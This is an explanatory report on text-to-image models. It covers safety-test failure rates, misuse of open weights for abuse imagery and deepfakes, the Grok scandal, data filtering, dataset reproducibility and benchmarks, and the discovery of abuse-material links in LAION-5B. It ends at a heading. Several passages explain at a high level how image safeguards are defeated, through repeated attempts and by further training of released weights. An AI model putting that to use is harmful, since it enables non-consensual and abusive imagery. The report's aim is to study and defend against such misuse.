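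The 1.09 percent failure rate of the newer GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst comes from a similar test. The system blocked 21.9 percent of the prompts, and 77.0 percent led to a harmless picture. For sexual content, the failure rate was 0.52 percent, and the system blocked 89.1 percent of prompts. The highest failure rate, 2.86 percent, was for a category covering violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. OpenAI cautions that it chose the prompts to provoke violations, so the figures don't measure how often forbidden pictures appear in ordinary use. The prompts were also fixed, whereas real users can keep inventing new ones.

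A low failure rate offers less protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $r$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

$$P = 1-(1-r)^n$$

With $r = 0.0109$, the chance of getting at least one forbidden picture in 100 attempts is about 67 percent. Suspending users would lower this chance considerably. In OpenAI's test, the system blocked about 20 requests for every forbidden picture it let through, so the company would have plenty of warning about a persistent user. If it closed an account after five blocks, the chance of the user seeing a forbidden picture first would be about 22 percent. These calculations assume that every attempt is equally likely to succeed and that the user doesn't open another account. OpenAI's card mentions suspensions only in connection with biological risks and doesn't report how many there were.

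### Misuse of downloadable models

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) contains some of the strongest evidence for the safety argument. The foundation is a British charity whose analysts find child sexual abuse material online and work to have it removed. In 2025, they assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic depictions of such abuse, 14 percent more than in 2024. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443.

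The foundation calls open-source models the "tool of choice" for offenders who make this material, because the models run privately and without effective moderation. Its analysts have also seen offenders warn each other against hosted tools, including Grok's image generator, for fear of being traced. Some forums ban members who try to use such tools. Hosting a model can therefore deter people even when its checks are imperfect.

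The Internet Watch Foundation doesn't break down the 8,029 items by the tool that produced them, so its figures can't show how much of the abuse depends on downloadable weights. Its remark about offenders' preferences comes from watching communities that highly value anonymity, and people elsewhere may choose differently. The totals also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, as the foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* acknowledges. It adds that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025, which is a plausible cause of the rise in videos.

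Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, studied a different kind of misuse, in which people adapt models to generate pictures of a particular real person. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, they counted 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads in total. Some of the people depicted were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

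The researchers also labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and FLUX by hand, using their names and descriptions. They found 2,083 that depicted real people, 96 percent of them women. None of the model descriptions they examined mentioned the person's consent.

For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues didn't run any of the models, so the study measures the supply of models and interest in them, not the number of harmful pictures made. A download may lead to no pictures or to thousands, and some may be harmless. About 15 percent of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy", and fewer than 1 percent had openly pornographic tags. But uploaders had a reason to hide a sexual purpose, because the site prohibited sexual depictions of real people.

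The study also provides some evidence against a common objection to the safety argument, that withholding another model does little good when similar ones are already available. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released FLUX. By December, 44 percent of the small add-ons for FLUX on Civitai depicted real people. Other causes may have contributed, but the timing suggests that a better downloadable model can increase misuse even when older ones are easy to get.

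Websites that host models can restrict which ones they distribute. In the hand-labelled sample, models of real people made up about 18 percent of the variants on Civitai but only 4 percent of those on Hugging Face, whose rules prohibit content published without the consent of the people it shows. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Civitai sample consisted only of add-ons, the type of model people usually make to depict one person. In May 2025, Civitai promised to remove all models of identifiable people, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025). Removal makes the models harder to find but doesn't delete the copies people already have.

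### Misuse of Grok's hosted image tool

The Grok scandal shows how badly a hosted service can fail. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask xAI's chatbot to alter photographs of real people, and many used it to sexualise women and children without their consent. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X over 11 days. With the help of AI, the group classified 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualised, which suggests a total of about 3 million.

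The group's definition of "sexualised" included people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, so not all of the 3 million were pornographic. The New York Times gave a second estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

The group also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children. This estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so with sampling error the true number could be anywhere from roughly 18,000 to 28,000, even if every image was classified correctly. The group's category is probably wider than the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, though some commentators describe all 23,000 images that way. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the sample were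 still on X on 15 January.

These numbers are not enough to determine whether hosted or downloadable models do more harm. The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts assess material under British law, while the campaign group extrapolated from a sample that it had sorted with AI. Grok's pictures were unusually easy to count because the chatbot posted them in public, but nobody can take a random sample of what people make on their own computers.

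The two sets of evidence suggest that hosting deters some people much more than others. Offenders on hidden forums avoided Grok because they feared being traced, while users of X asked it for sexualised pictures in public. A hosted tool also needs no installation, and Grok was built into X, where the results could spread immediately. The safety argument therefore depends on the host using its powers.

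xAI announced restrictions in January. In June, Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's website, and instructions for getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

Even so, the victims and the authorities have a company to pursue. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court in July to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission have also opened investigations. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats the Commission's case as a test of whether Europe will enforce its existing rules. A court can also order a developer to stop distributing weights,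 but it can't make the developer repair copies already on other people's computers.

### Filtering the data before release

Developers who want to release their weights can reply that they will remove harmful material from the training data so that the model never learns to produce it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes an early test of this idea on GLIDE, an older generator. OpenAI trained one version on the full data and another, with identical settings, on the data without the images its filters had flagged as sexual or violent. The filtered version generally produced less explicit and graphic content, though OpenAI didn't publish a figure for the reduction.

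The filters for DALL-E 2 removed about 5 percent of the dataset, most of it harmless, because OpenAI preferred to discard too much rather than too little. They also skewed the remaining data, reducing the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14 percent and "man" by 6 percent. When asked for "a ceo", the filtered GLIDE model produced images of almost only men.

OpenAI corrected this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. A small classifier estimated the probability that each image came from the full dataset rather than the filtered one. An image with a probability of 0.8 received a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. This reduced the changes in both words to about 1 percent.

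Later research is less encouraging about filtering as a defence. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing pictures of children from training data would stop a model from producing abuse material. Removing only illegal images isn't enough, because a generator can combine what it learned from separate, legal pictures. Child-safety groups therefore advise developers to keep children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

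The researchers tried more than 20 automated ways of finding children in image datasets, and the best found 94 percent of the children. At that rate, filtering a dataset with 50 million pictures of children would leave 3 million. They then trained models on filtered versions of two public datasets. For legal and ethical reasons, they tested the models with a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, and human raters judged the results.

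Filtering made the substitute only slightly harder to produce. Anyone with the weights could undo the effect with some further training, even when the filter had been perfect. The filtered models also got worse at depicting legitimate subjects related to children, such as playgrounds. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters give limited protection to hosted models and none to downloadable ones.

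The substitute may be easier or harder to produce than the real thing, and the models were small versions of an old design, so the exact difficulty may differ for newer generators. The problem of further training applies more generally. Filtering is still worthwhile because it can reduce accidental and casual misuse, but it doesn't answer the safety argument against releasing weights.

A more drastic filter can work better. In an earlier experiment that Creţu and colleagues describe, researchers removed all pictures of people from the training data and afterwards couldn't get the model to draw any. But they only tried prompting the model, not training it further, and few customers would want a generator that can't draw people.

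These results also show why outsiders need information about filters. Creţu and colleagues had the datasets, so they could measure how many pictures a filter missed. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 does not report a miss rate.

### What the safety argument justifies withholding

The evidence on misuse mostly concerns weights. The table applies it to the other things a developer might publish; the verdicts are estimates.

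| Item | How withholding it could limit misuse | Strength of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Users can't remove the checks or adapt the model privately | Strong for a model better than those already available |
| Exact rules and thresholds of a hosted service's checks | Users find it harder to get around them | Fairly strong |
| Training code | A well-funded group finds it harder to build its own unfiltered model | Weak at present |
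| Code for filtering the training data | Someone finds it harder to slip harmful images past the filter | Weak |
| Size, sources and a description of the data | Hardly at all | Very weak |

The case for withholding weights is strongest when a model is more capable than those people can already download. The Internet Watch Foundation cites an estimate that open models trail commercial services by several months. If that is right, withholding the weights of a leading generator delays misuse of its newest abilities, though perhaps not for long. Even a short delay gives companies and police time to prepare.

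Training code is a less likely route to misuse than published weights because training a competitive generator from scratch is expensive. People who want to remove safeguards can adapt published weights cheaply with tools that are already public. If developers learned to make weights that resist adaptation, retraining from scratch would become the obvious way around the protection, and the code would matter more.

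Publishing the images raises separate safety questions, including whether the dataset leads people to illegal pictures or lets someone poison it with harmful ones. A company can say that it trained on a particular public dataset, or on 2 billion images from the web, without raising any of these concerns or helping anybody make a deepfake. The safety argument also doesn't rule out giving auditors confidential access. The foundation welcomes a British government plan to let it and other approved bodies test whether AI models can produce abuse material.

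OpenAI and Google disclosed far more about their training data in 2022 than they do in their current documents, even though they were then citing safety to justify much tighter limits on access. OpenAI published the share of images its filters removed and how filtering affected the captions, and reported that removing near-duplicates had cut almost a quarter of the dataset. Google named LAION-400M and gave the approximate size of its internal data. Fear of misuse therefore doesn't explain why they now disclose less.

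## Can results be reproduced without the original data?

When a developer withholds its training data, other teams can still try to get equally good results with pictures that anyone can download. Success would be useful, but strict reproduction requires the original data.

In the earlier invented example, a developer's new model scored 75. If another team reaches 75 with its own pictures, the secret data isn't needed to get that score. But the match doesn't explain why the developer's model improved, and we learn even less from a failed match, because the second team may have had less money or skill. A match is often enough for people who want a good model to build on, but checking the developer's explanation of its success requires the original data.

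### How quickly an index dataset decays

An index dataset such as LAION-5B is only useful while the pictures it lists stay online.

*Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that about 10 percent of the LAION-5B links its researchers tried were dead. In *CommonCanvas* (2023, published at CVPR 2024), Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues could get only 1.1 billion of the roughly 2 billion images in the dataset's English part, which they attributed to dead links. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) cites a Pew Research Center finding that about 38 percent of the web pages that existed in 2013 were gone a decade later.

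If a fraction $f$ of the links still works after $s$ years, and links keep dying at the same yearly rate, the fraction that works after $t$ years is

$$F(t)=f^{\,t/s}$$

The table shows the results of this formula for LAION-5B's 5.85 billion addresses, assuming that all of them worked on the release date, 31 March 2022, and that each team tried its links shortly before publishing.

| Measurement | Still working | Loss per year | LAION-5B addresses working in December 2026 | In March 2032 |
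|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from 2013 (Pew) | 62% after 10 years | 5% | 4.7 billion (80%) | 3.6 billion (62%) |
| Sample of LAION-5B links | 90% after 1.2 years | 8% | 3.9 billion (66%) | 2.4 billion (42%) |
| Bulk download of the English part | 55% after 1.5 years | 33% | 0.9 billion (15%) | 0.1 billion (2%) |

The last row probably underestimates how many pictures are still online. Bulk downloads also fail when a server is slow or blocks automated visitors, and those failures don't compound every year as dead links do. Some links were also dead before LAION published them, which makes the early losses look faster than the later ones. The middle row is a reasonable guess at how many pictures are still online, though a research team could probably download fewer. Some of the working links will also lead to a different picture from the one LAION scored.

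*Theia* (2026) describes a workaround for images that can't be downloaded. Its team wanted 100,000 pictures from Incidents1M, an index of disaster photographs, but some links were dead and some websites blocked bots. Whenever a download failed permanently, the software replaced the address with one of the 1.7 million others on the list. This produces the right number of pictures, but another team that runs the same software later will get a different set.

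Missing training pictures may hardly affect a model's average scores. Gokaslan and colleagues trained the Stable Diffusion 2 design on random subsets of their LAION download and found that automatic measures of quality got worse only at 1 million pictures. Similarly, *i1* cut a set of 13.7 million pictures to 0.4 million with only a slight loss in scores, provided that each picture had five captions. At 0.1 million, the scores dropped substantially. Losing a third of LAION at random would therefore probably leave a benchmark score almost unchanged. It would do much more damage to research that depends on particular pictures, such as studies of whether a model memorised a certain photograph or where it picked up an artist's style.

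The remedy is to store the images, if the law allows it. *Public Domain 12M* stores images that its creators understand to be in the public domain. If an image must be removed, they replace it with one of about 25 million spares, matching its content, size and predicted beauty as closely as they can. This changes the dataset slightly, but its overall statistics stay much the same.

### Matching Stable Diffusion 2 with licensed photographs

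Since a model apparently didn't need billions of pictures, Gokaslan and colleagues tried to match Stable Diffusion 2 by training on Creative Commons photographs from Flickr. They found 67 million whose licences allow adaptation, including 26 million that also allow commercial use. Fewer than a third had any alt text, and it was often just a title or a web address, so the team used a captioning model, BLIP-2, to describe every photograph.

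Human raters then compared pairs of pictures, one from Stable Diffusion 2 and one from a CommonCanvas model. When both models had the same network design, the raters preferred the CommonCanvas picture 37 or 38 percent of the time, depending on which licences its training set included. A third CommonCanvas model used the network of Stable Diffusion XL, which is three times as large, and the raters showed no statistically significant preference between it and Stable Diffusion 2. Training on the licensed data apparently lowered picture quality, and a bigger network made up for it.

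The overall tie also conceals differences between subjects. The CommonCanvas models did worse on faces, general photography and paintings. Asked for Elsa from the film *Frozen*, Stable Diffusion 2 drew a recognisable Elsa and a small CommonCanvas model didn't, which some users would count as a fault and Disney presumably wouldn't. (Some indirect prompts still produced figures that closely resembled Elsa or Harry Potter.)

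### What GenEval and DPG measure

Human studies are expensive and hard to repeat, so most recent papers rely on automatic tests. One such test, GenEval, uses short prompts about everyday objects and checks the resulting pictures with an object-detection program. Its six parts cover single objects, pairs of different objects, counting, colours, position and colour attribution (giving each of two objects its own colour). The overall score is the average of the six part scores and runs from 0 to 1.

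DPG-Bench (DPG) has longer and denser prompts. A 77-word example that *i1* quotes in part asks for a brightly coloured floral handbag on a reflective metal table, next to a freshly sliced avocado, with silverware and a clear glass water bottle beside the avocado. Another AI model answers questions about whether the details appear in the picture. The score runs from 0 to 100.

Both tests measure how closely a picture follows its prompt. A portrait with waxy skin and dull lighting can still get a perfect score if it shows everything in the prompt in the right place.

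### Matching FLUX.1 with 1.2 million pictures

In *How Far Can We Go With ImageNet for Text-to-Image Generation?*, Degeorge, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reduced the data much further than CommonCanvas did, using only the standard 1.2 million ImageNet pictures. ImageNet is stable and easy to obtain, but it has category labels instead of captions.

A first attempt with captions such as "an image of golden retriever" scored only 0.11 on GenEval. Such captions leave out the grass behind the dog and never mention people, because ImageNet has no category for them. When a model called LLaVA wrote long captions for the same pictures, the score rose to 0.55.

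The team then pasted small pictures of one category onto pictures of another to train the model on more combinations of objects. In one design they tested, this raised the score from 0.51 to 0.61. During training, they also gave the model each picture's ratings from several reward models, which are programs that predict human preferences. The final model has 1 billion weights and scored 0.67 on GenEval, the same as FLUX.1 [dev], an earlier Black Forest Labs model with 12 billion. The standard training setup takes about 500 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, which is within reach of many university groups.

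The small dataset appears to have limited the model. Enlarging the network didn't improve its GenEval score, and Degeorge and colleagues suspect that the smallest version had already learned most of what it could from ImageNet about combining objects. A developer with a bigger budget might therefore gain little from this recipe, though a larger dataset could still help.

### How MONET went from 2.9 billion pictures to 103.8 million

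*MONET*, from the AI marketing company Jasper, combines six existing open datasets with newly generated pictures. Nearly all of the raw material comes from the English part of LAION and from COYO, another large collection of web images.

| Stage | What Jasper removed | Pictures left |
|---|---|---|
| Raw material | – | 2.9 billion |
| Size and beauty | From LAION and COYO, pictures smaller than 512 × 512 pixels or with a predicted beauty score below 5 | About 91 million from these two sources |
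| Merging | Duplicates within each source, while adding the smaller datasets and the generated pictures | 121.1 million |
| Safety | LAION pictures missing from its cleaned re-release, and any picture that one of three detectors flagged as unsafe | 118.6 million |
| Duplicates | Copies across sources, including cropped, mirrored and recoloured versions | 111.5 million |
| Sources and watermarks | Remaining small pictures, addresses of known stock agencies, and probable watermarks | 103.8 million |

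When Jasper announced *MONET* in May 2026, it gave a total of 104.9 million. The current paper gives a lower figure, so anyone repeating an experiment needs to know which version the original experiment used. Jasper keeps old versions online for this reason.

The first filter discards about 97 percent of the pictures from LAION and COYO, and the later stages together remove 14 percent of the merged collection. The beauty scores come from LAION's own predictor, the kind of program used to create the LAION-Aesthetics data on which Stability AI trained its earliest Stable Diffusion models. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that researchers have studied the biases of LAION's datasets but paid little attention to this predictor. MONET may therefore share some of Stable Diffusion's aesthetic biases, although Jasper chose its pictures independently.

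The duplicate filter can treat two bar charts as copies if they share a template, even when they show different data and have different titles. This removes images that could have helped a model learn to write text, which is one of the weak points of the model Jasper trained on MONET.

To test the whole process, Jasper trained one model on MONET and an identical one on 103.8 million random pictures from the raw material. The MONET model did better on GenEval, on a measure of how well pictures match their prompts, and on predicted beauty. The last result is partly circular, because Jasper had used predicted beauty to choose MONET's pictures. The experiment also can't show which stages helped.

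Making the dataset took about 175,000 hours on Nvidia chips, and writing new captions accounted for 79 percent of that. Sharing the finished captions therefore saves other teams far more computing time than sharing a list of pictures would. Outsiders can train on the same data, but they can't exactly repeat the selection because Jasper hasn't released its full filtering code and used some private detectors.

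### MONET's test of AI-generated pictures

Jasper generated about 13 percent of MONET using Z-Image and two FLUX models. To test whether such pictures help, it trained six small models on different mixtures of real ImageNet pictures and pictures from FLUX.2-klein-4B. It then compared the models' output with real ImageNet pictures using a measure called FID (lower is better), and measured how much the pictures for a single prompt varied.

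| Share of AI-generated pictures | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 15.0 |
| Variety (higher is better) | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

Generated pictures did no obvious harm as long as at least a quarter of the data was real. Without any real pictures, FID roughly doubled and variety fell. The announcement gives the best share as around 50 percent, but the paper reports the lowest FID at 75 percent. The exact optimum is uncertain because differences of a few tenths may be due to chance and FID often disagrees with human judgement. *MONET* also leaves open whether the results hold for large-scale training.

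The 13 percent figure understates how much Jasper's main model, which has about 4 billion weights, depended on generated pictures. Jasper began training it on 75 percent generated pictures, then reduced the share to 50 and later 30 percent. Someone who knew only the contents of the dataset would not know this.

### Equal scores and unequal pictures

The table compares the ImageNet and MONET models with models whose developers keep their data private. The figures for FLUX.1 [dev] come from Degeorge and colleagues, and those for the other models with private data come from *MONET*.

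| Model | One object | Two objects | Counting | Colours | Position | Colour attribution | GenEval overall | DPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet model | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 81.2 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 84.0 |
| MONET model | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 85.56 |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 85.15 |
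| Z-Image (Alibaba) | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 88.14 |
| Qwen-Image (Alibaba) | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 88.32 |

The ImageNet model and FLUX.1 [dev] have the same GenEval score, but FLUX.1 is much better at generating the right number of objects, while the ImageNet model is better at positions and colours.

FLUX.1 [dev] and the ImageNet model differ more in how much people are likely to enjoy their pictures. On ImageReward, a program trained to predict human preferences, FLUX.1 [dev] scored 1.19 and the ImageNet model 0.73. The 0.73 may overstate the ImageNet model's appeal, since its training used the ratings of reward models. In a separate test, adding those ratings raised a smaller version's score from −0.12 to 0.29.

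The MONET model scores slightly higher than GPT Image 1 on DPG, which is a good reason not to treat the test as a ranking of quality. In 2025, GPT Image 1 was at or near the top of public rankings in which people choose between pictures from two unnamed models. It also scores 91.0 to the MONET model's 79.6 in the DPG category that includes writing text, and Jasper acknowledges that its model can't render text faithfully.

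Jasper has left human preference studies of its model to future work. Its comparison also omits the current leaders, including Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5, which OpenAI released after GPT Image 1. The evidence supports the claim that Jasper's model follows prompts as well as some older or smaller models, but not that it matches the best systems of December 2026.

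The *i1* model beats some much larger open-weight models, including FLUX.1 [dev], on average across five tests. This average is weak evidence about which model's pictures people would prefer, because the team describes only one of the tests, PRISM, as rating beauty as well as accuracy.

Scores also depend on how researchers enter the prompts. One of the test models in *i1*, trained only on long captions, scored 0.17 on GenEval's short prompts. When the team repeated each prompt 12 times, it scored 0.49, and when a language model expanded the prompts into paragraphs, it scored 0.73. That gain of 0.56 is larger than the gap between Stable Diffusion 1.5, at 0.43, and Qwen-Image. Degeorge and colleagues also lengthened the prompts in their GenEval tests. A comparison is fair only if every model's prompts are prepared the same way, so researchers need to publish their testing code along with the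 score.

### How independent the open datasets are

All three projects used AI models that other organisations had already trained, often on undisclosed or web-scraped data.

| Project | Pictures | Captions written by | Other ready-made parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonCanvas | Flickr photographs under Creative Commons licences | BLIP-2, trained on LAION-400M | A text encoder trained on LAION data |
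| ImageNet model | ImageNet | LLaVA | Stable Diffusion's image compressor, Google's T5 text encoder, reward models |
| MONET model | 62% from LAION and COYO, 13% AI-generated, the rest from smaller open datasets | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three other models | Alibaba's Qwen3 text encoder, an image compressor from the SANA-1.5 model |

When Jasper says its model was trained exclusively on MONET, it means only the image network. The claim doesn't cover the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers for that network, or the image compressor, which lets the network work on a smaller version of each picture.

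Gokaslan and colleagues compare using captioning models to a game of telephone. BLIP-2 might describe a picture of Snoopy as a black and white cartoon dog with black ears. The image generator then learns from that caption without seeing the LAION pictures that taught BLIP-2 to recognise dogs. They argue that little of the original material survives this process, which is plausible when it comes to copying particular pictures. But general knowledge is passed on, and the jump from 0.11 to 0.55 with LLaVA's captions suggests that this knowledge can account for much of a model's success.

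Private data can influence a new model more directly through AI-generated training pictures. Jasper trained its model partly on pictures from Z-Image, which would have passed on some of what Z-Image learned from Alibaba's private data. Even if Jasper's model had matched Z-Image's score, this wouldn't have shown that the private data was unnecessary. *i1* used public collections of pictures generated by OpenAI, Midjourney and FLUX models. When the team left out all AI-generated pictures, the score fell on PRISM, the test that also rates beauty, so part of a fully open model's quality can come from closed models.

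Other teams can repeat the experiments despite this dependence on other models. Jasper publishes the captions that Gemini wrote and the pictures that Z-Image made, so teams can train on them even after those models are no longer available. But matching results are limited evidence of how much data the field needs, because someone had to train the captioning models and the older generators first.

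Some of MONET's pictures are also subject to the web's copyright problems. Jasper releases the dataset under a licence that allows commercial use, but it doesn't own the photographs from LAION and COYO. It removed 2.42 million pictures whose web addresses contained the names of stock agencies, but says that this isn't legal clearance. A copy of an agency's photograph on somebody's blog would pass that test, unless it had a visible watermark. CommonCanvas has a stronger claim to be independent of these copyright problems, since its photographs came with licences.

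### What code and training records add

A developer can contribute without releasing its data. For example, the photo-editing software company Photoroom promised in *We're training a text-to-image model from scratch and open-sourcing it* to publish the code, weights and research process, but didn't mention releasing the training images. It later released a model called PRX.

The post lists five network designs, two image compressors and several training techniques that the team tested. The team trained an early model with 1.2 billion weights for 1.4 million steps on 64 Nvidia H200 chips, which took less than nine days, or under 14,000 chip-hours. Photoroom also generated images from the same prompt and the same starting noise at every saved stage of training, so readers can see how the model improved.

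The most useful part is a graph of the validation loss, which is the model's error on pictures kept out of training. The team began with REPA, a technique that pushes the network's internal values towards those of an existing image-recognition model. REPA made the model learn faster at first, but when the team switched it off later, the loss fell further. Somebody who had only the final weights couldn't have discovered this, and a short paper might have reported only that the model used REPA.

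The graph is evidence but not proof, because Photoroom made its changes one after another in a single run. The loss might have kept falling with REPA switched on, and the company said it was running more experiments to find out. With the code, outsiders could test this by training two models on MONET, one with REPA on throughout and one with it switched off halfway, to see whether the same pattern appears. Jasper has reduced the compute needed for small experiments like this with nano-t2i, a training program for MONET that, according to the announcement of *MONET*, gets good results in about a day on one H200. Outsiders couldn't compare their losses directly with Photoroom's without the same validation pictures, because some pictures are easier to predict than others.

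## Does publishing a dataset spread harm or help to remove it?

The web contains illegal and private pictures, so datasets collected from it do too. Publishing such a dataset, even as an index of links, helps outsiders find those pictures, whether they want to have them removed or to look at them. When LAION released LAION-5B in 2022, it warned that some links could lead to disturbing content. Schuhmann and colleagues argued that open release would let researchers investigate dangers that might otherwise go unnoticed. Researchers did find serious problems, but the dataset's openness also made those problems harder to fix.

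### The first audits

*Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) audited LAION-400M and found pornography, slurs, stereotypes, and pictures and captions depicting rape. Google later cited this audit in its paper on Imagen. A later audit, *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), compared LAION-400M with the much larger English part of LAION-5B and found that the rate of hateful captions was nearly 12 percent higher in the larger dataset.

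Neither audit was designed to count child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In 2021, LAION's lead engineer wrote in a public chat that the team had tried to remove links to it but couldn't guarantee it had found them all, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). Outsiders had only anecdotes, partly because the law forbids most people to search for it.

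### Matching pictures that nobody may view

In the United States, viewing or possessing CSAM, even by accident, is a federal crime, so most researchers can't open a suspicious picture to check it. Instead, they compare hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from files. A few organisations, including the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), have analysts who may lawfully view the material. These organisations calculate and share the hashes of confirmed abuse images, and developers check them for matches with the hashes of their own files.

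The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the American clearing house for reports of CSAM. Its analysts review an image at least three times before NCMEC adds the image's hash to the list it shares with companies, according to the *2025 CyberTipline Report*. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

There are two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so an accidental match is practically impossible, but a resized copy escapes. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays similar when the picture does. Software reports a match when the distance $d$ between two hashes is small enough:

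$$d\big(h(x),h(y)\big)\le\tau$$

Here $x$ is a picture in the dataset, $y$ is a known abuse image, $h$ is the hash function and $\tau$ is a threshold that the developer chooses. A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures. Neither kind of hash can detect an abuse image that no organisation has seen before.

### What Stanford found in LAION-5B

David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, began investigating LAION-5B in September 2023 after the AI researcher Alex Champandard told him about a link whose Spanish caption appeared to describe child abuse. Champandard also noticed that someone had reported another suspicious entry to Hugging Face in August 2022. Seven months after that report, one of LAION-5B's engineers replied that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway.

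Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that Microsoft's PhotoDNA service accepts five requests a second by default, so checking all of LAION-5B would take 37 years. His team therefore started with links that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe. PhotoDNA fetched and checked each picture, so the researchers never had to download or view one. C3P's analysts examined the matches.

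The team then searched for entries similar to the confirmed matches, which gave it hundreds of thousands of new candidates to scan. For pictures that matched no known image, a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn estimated how likely they were to show abuse, and the team sent the highest-scoring ones to C3P. Finally, the team compared cryptographic hashes in the dataset's records with NCMEC's list.

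Thiel (2023) published the results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* on 20 December. LAION did its own check in 2024. The three main figures measure different things.

| Entries in LAION-5B | What the figure counts | Did anyone confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| 3,226 | Suspected CSAM in Stanford's study | In part |
| 1,008 | The suspected entries that outside experts validated | Yes |
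| 2,236 | Links that matched a hash list in LAION's 2024 check | Only those that Stanford's study had already covered |

LAION received 14 million hashes for its check from C3P, 2.2 million from the Internet Watch Foundation and 3,114 from Thiel. C3P's list produced 1,129 matches, the foundation's 18 and Thiel's 1,714, with some overlap. The result depends on whose list a developer uses, since C3P's produced about 81 matches per million hashes and the foundation's about eight.

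LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to CSAM that its partners knew of in July 2024, and says this figure refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands. Thiel considers his own count too low. About 30 percent of the links his team tried were already dead, and he guessed that the real number was two to five times what he had found. LAION's bound doesn't cover images missing from its partners' lists, and its exact hashes would miss altered copies of known images, so the bound doesn't establish how much CSAM the dataset linked to in total.

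### From LAION-5B to Re-LAION-5B

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford's report came out. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) said that European law required such data to be deleted immediately. It later complained that it had heard about the findings from Bloomberg instead of Stanford, which had known of the links for weeks or months. In computer security, researchers usually tell the affected organisation first so that it can act before the news spreads. LAION could have withdrawn the datasets sooner if Stanford had warned it.

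Stanford's researchers reported the web addresses to NCMEC and C3P. The original pictures were already being removed when the results came out, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. This is the best evidence that a public dataset can help to remove harmful material from the web itself. The 1,008 pictures would have been online even if LAION had not listed them, and investigators used the list to find them.

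The sites that host datasets keep a record of every change, so deleting only the few thousand suspected links would have published a list of them. LAION instead deleted about 65 million entries at once, or 1.1 percent of the dataset, by also removing entries that had both a very high score for unsafe content and suspicious words in their text. Someone who compares the old and new versions would find about 29,000 other entries for every suspected link.

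LAION released the result, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. A stricter version leaves out 176 million entries, including most of the pornography. People with an old copy can delete whatever is missing from the new version without learning which links were illegal. Other projects can do the same, as MONET did with its LAION pictures.

Re-LAION-5B contains no links that matched its partners' lists in July 2024, but it could still contain CSAM. Thiel wanted to go further and told 404 Media that the LAION datasets "kind of just need to be scratched", with any copies kept only for research.

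### Personal data in LAION-5B and CommonPool

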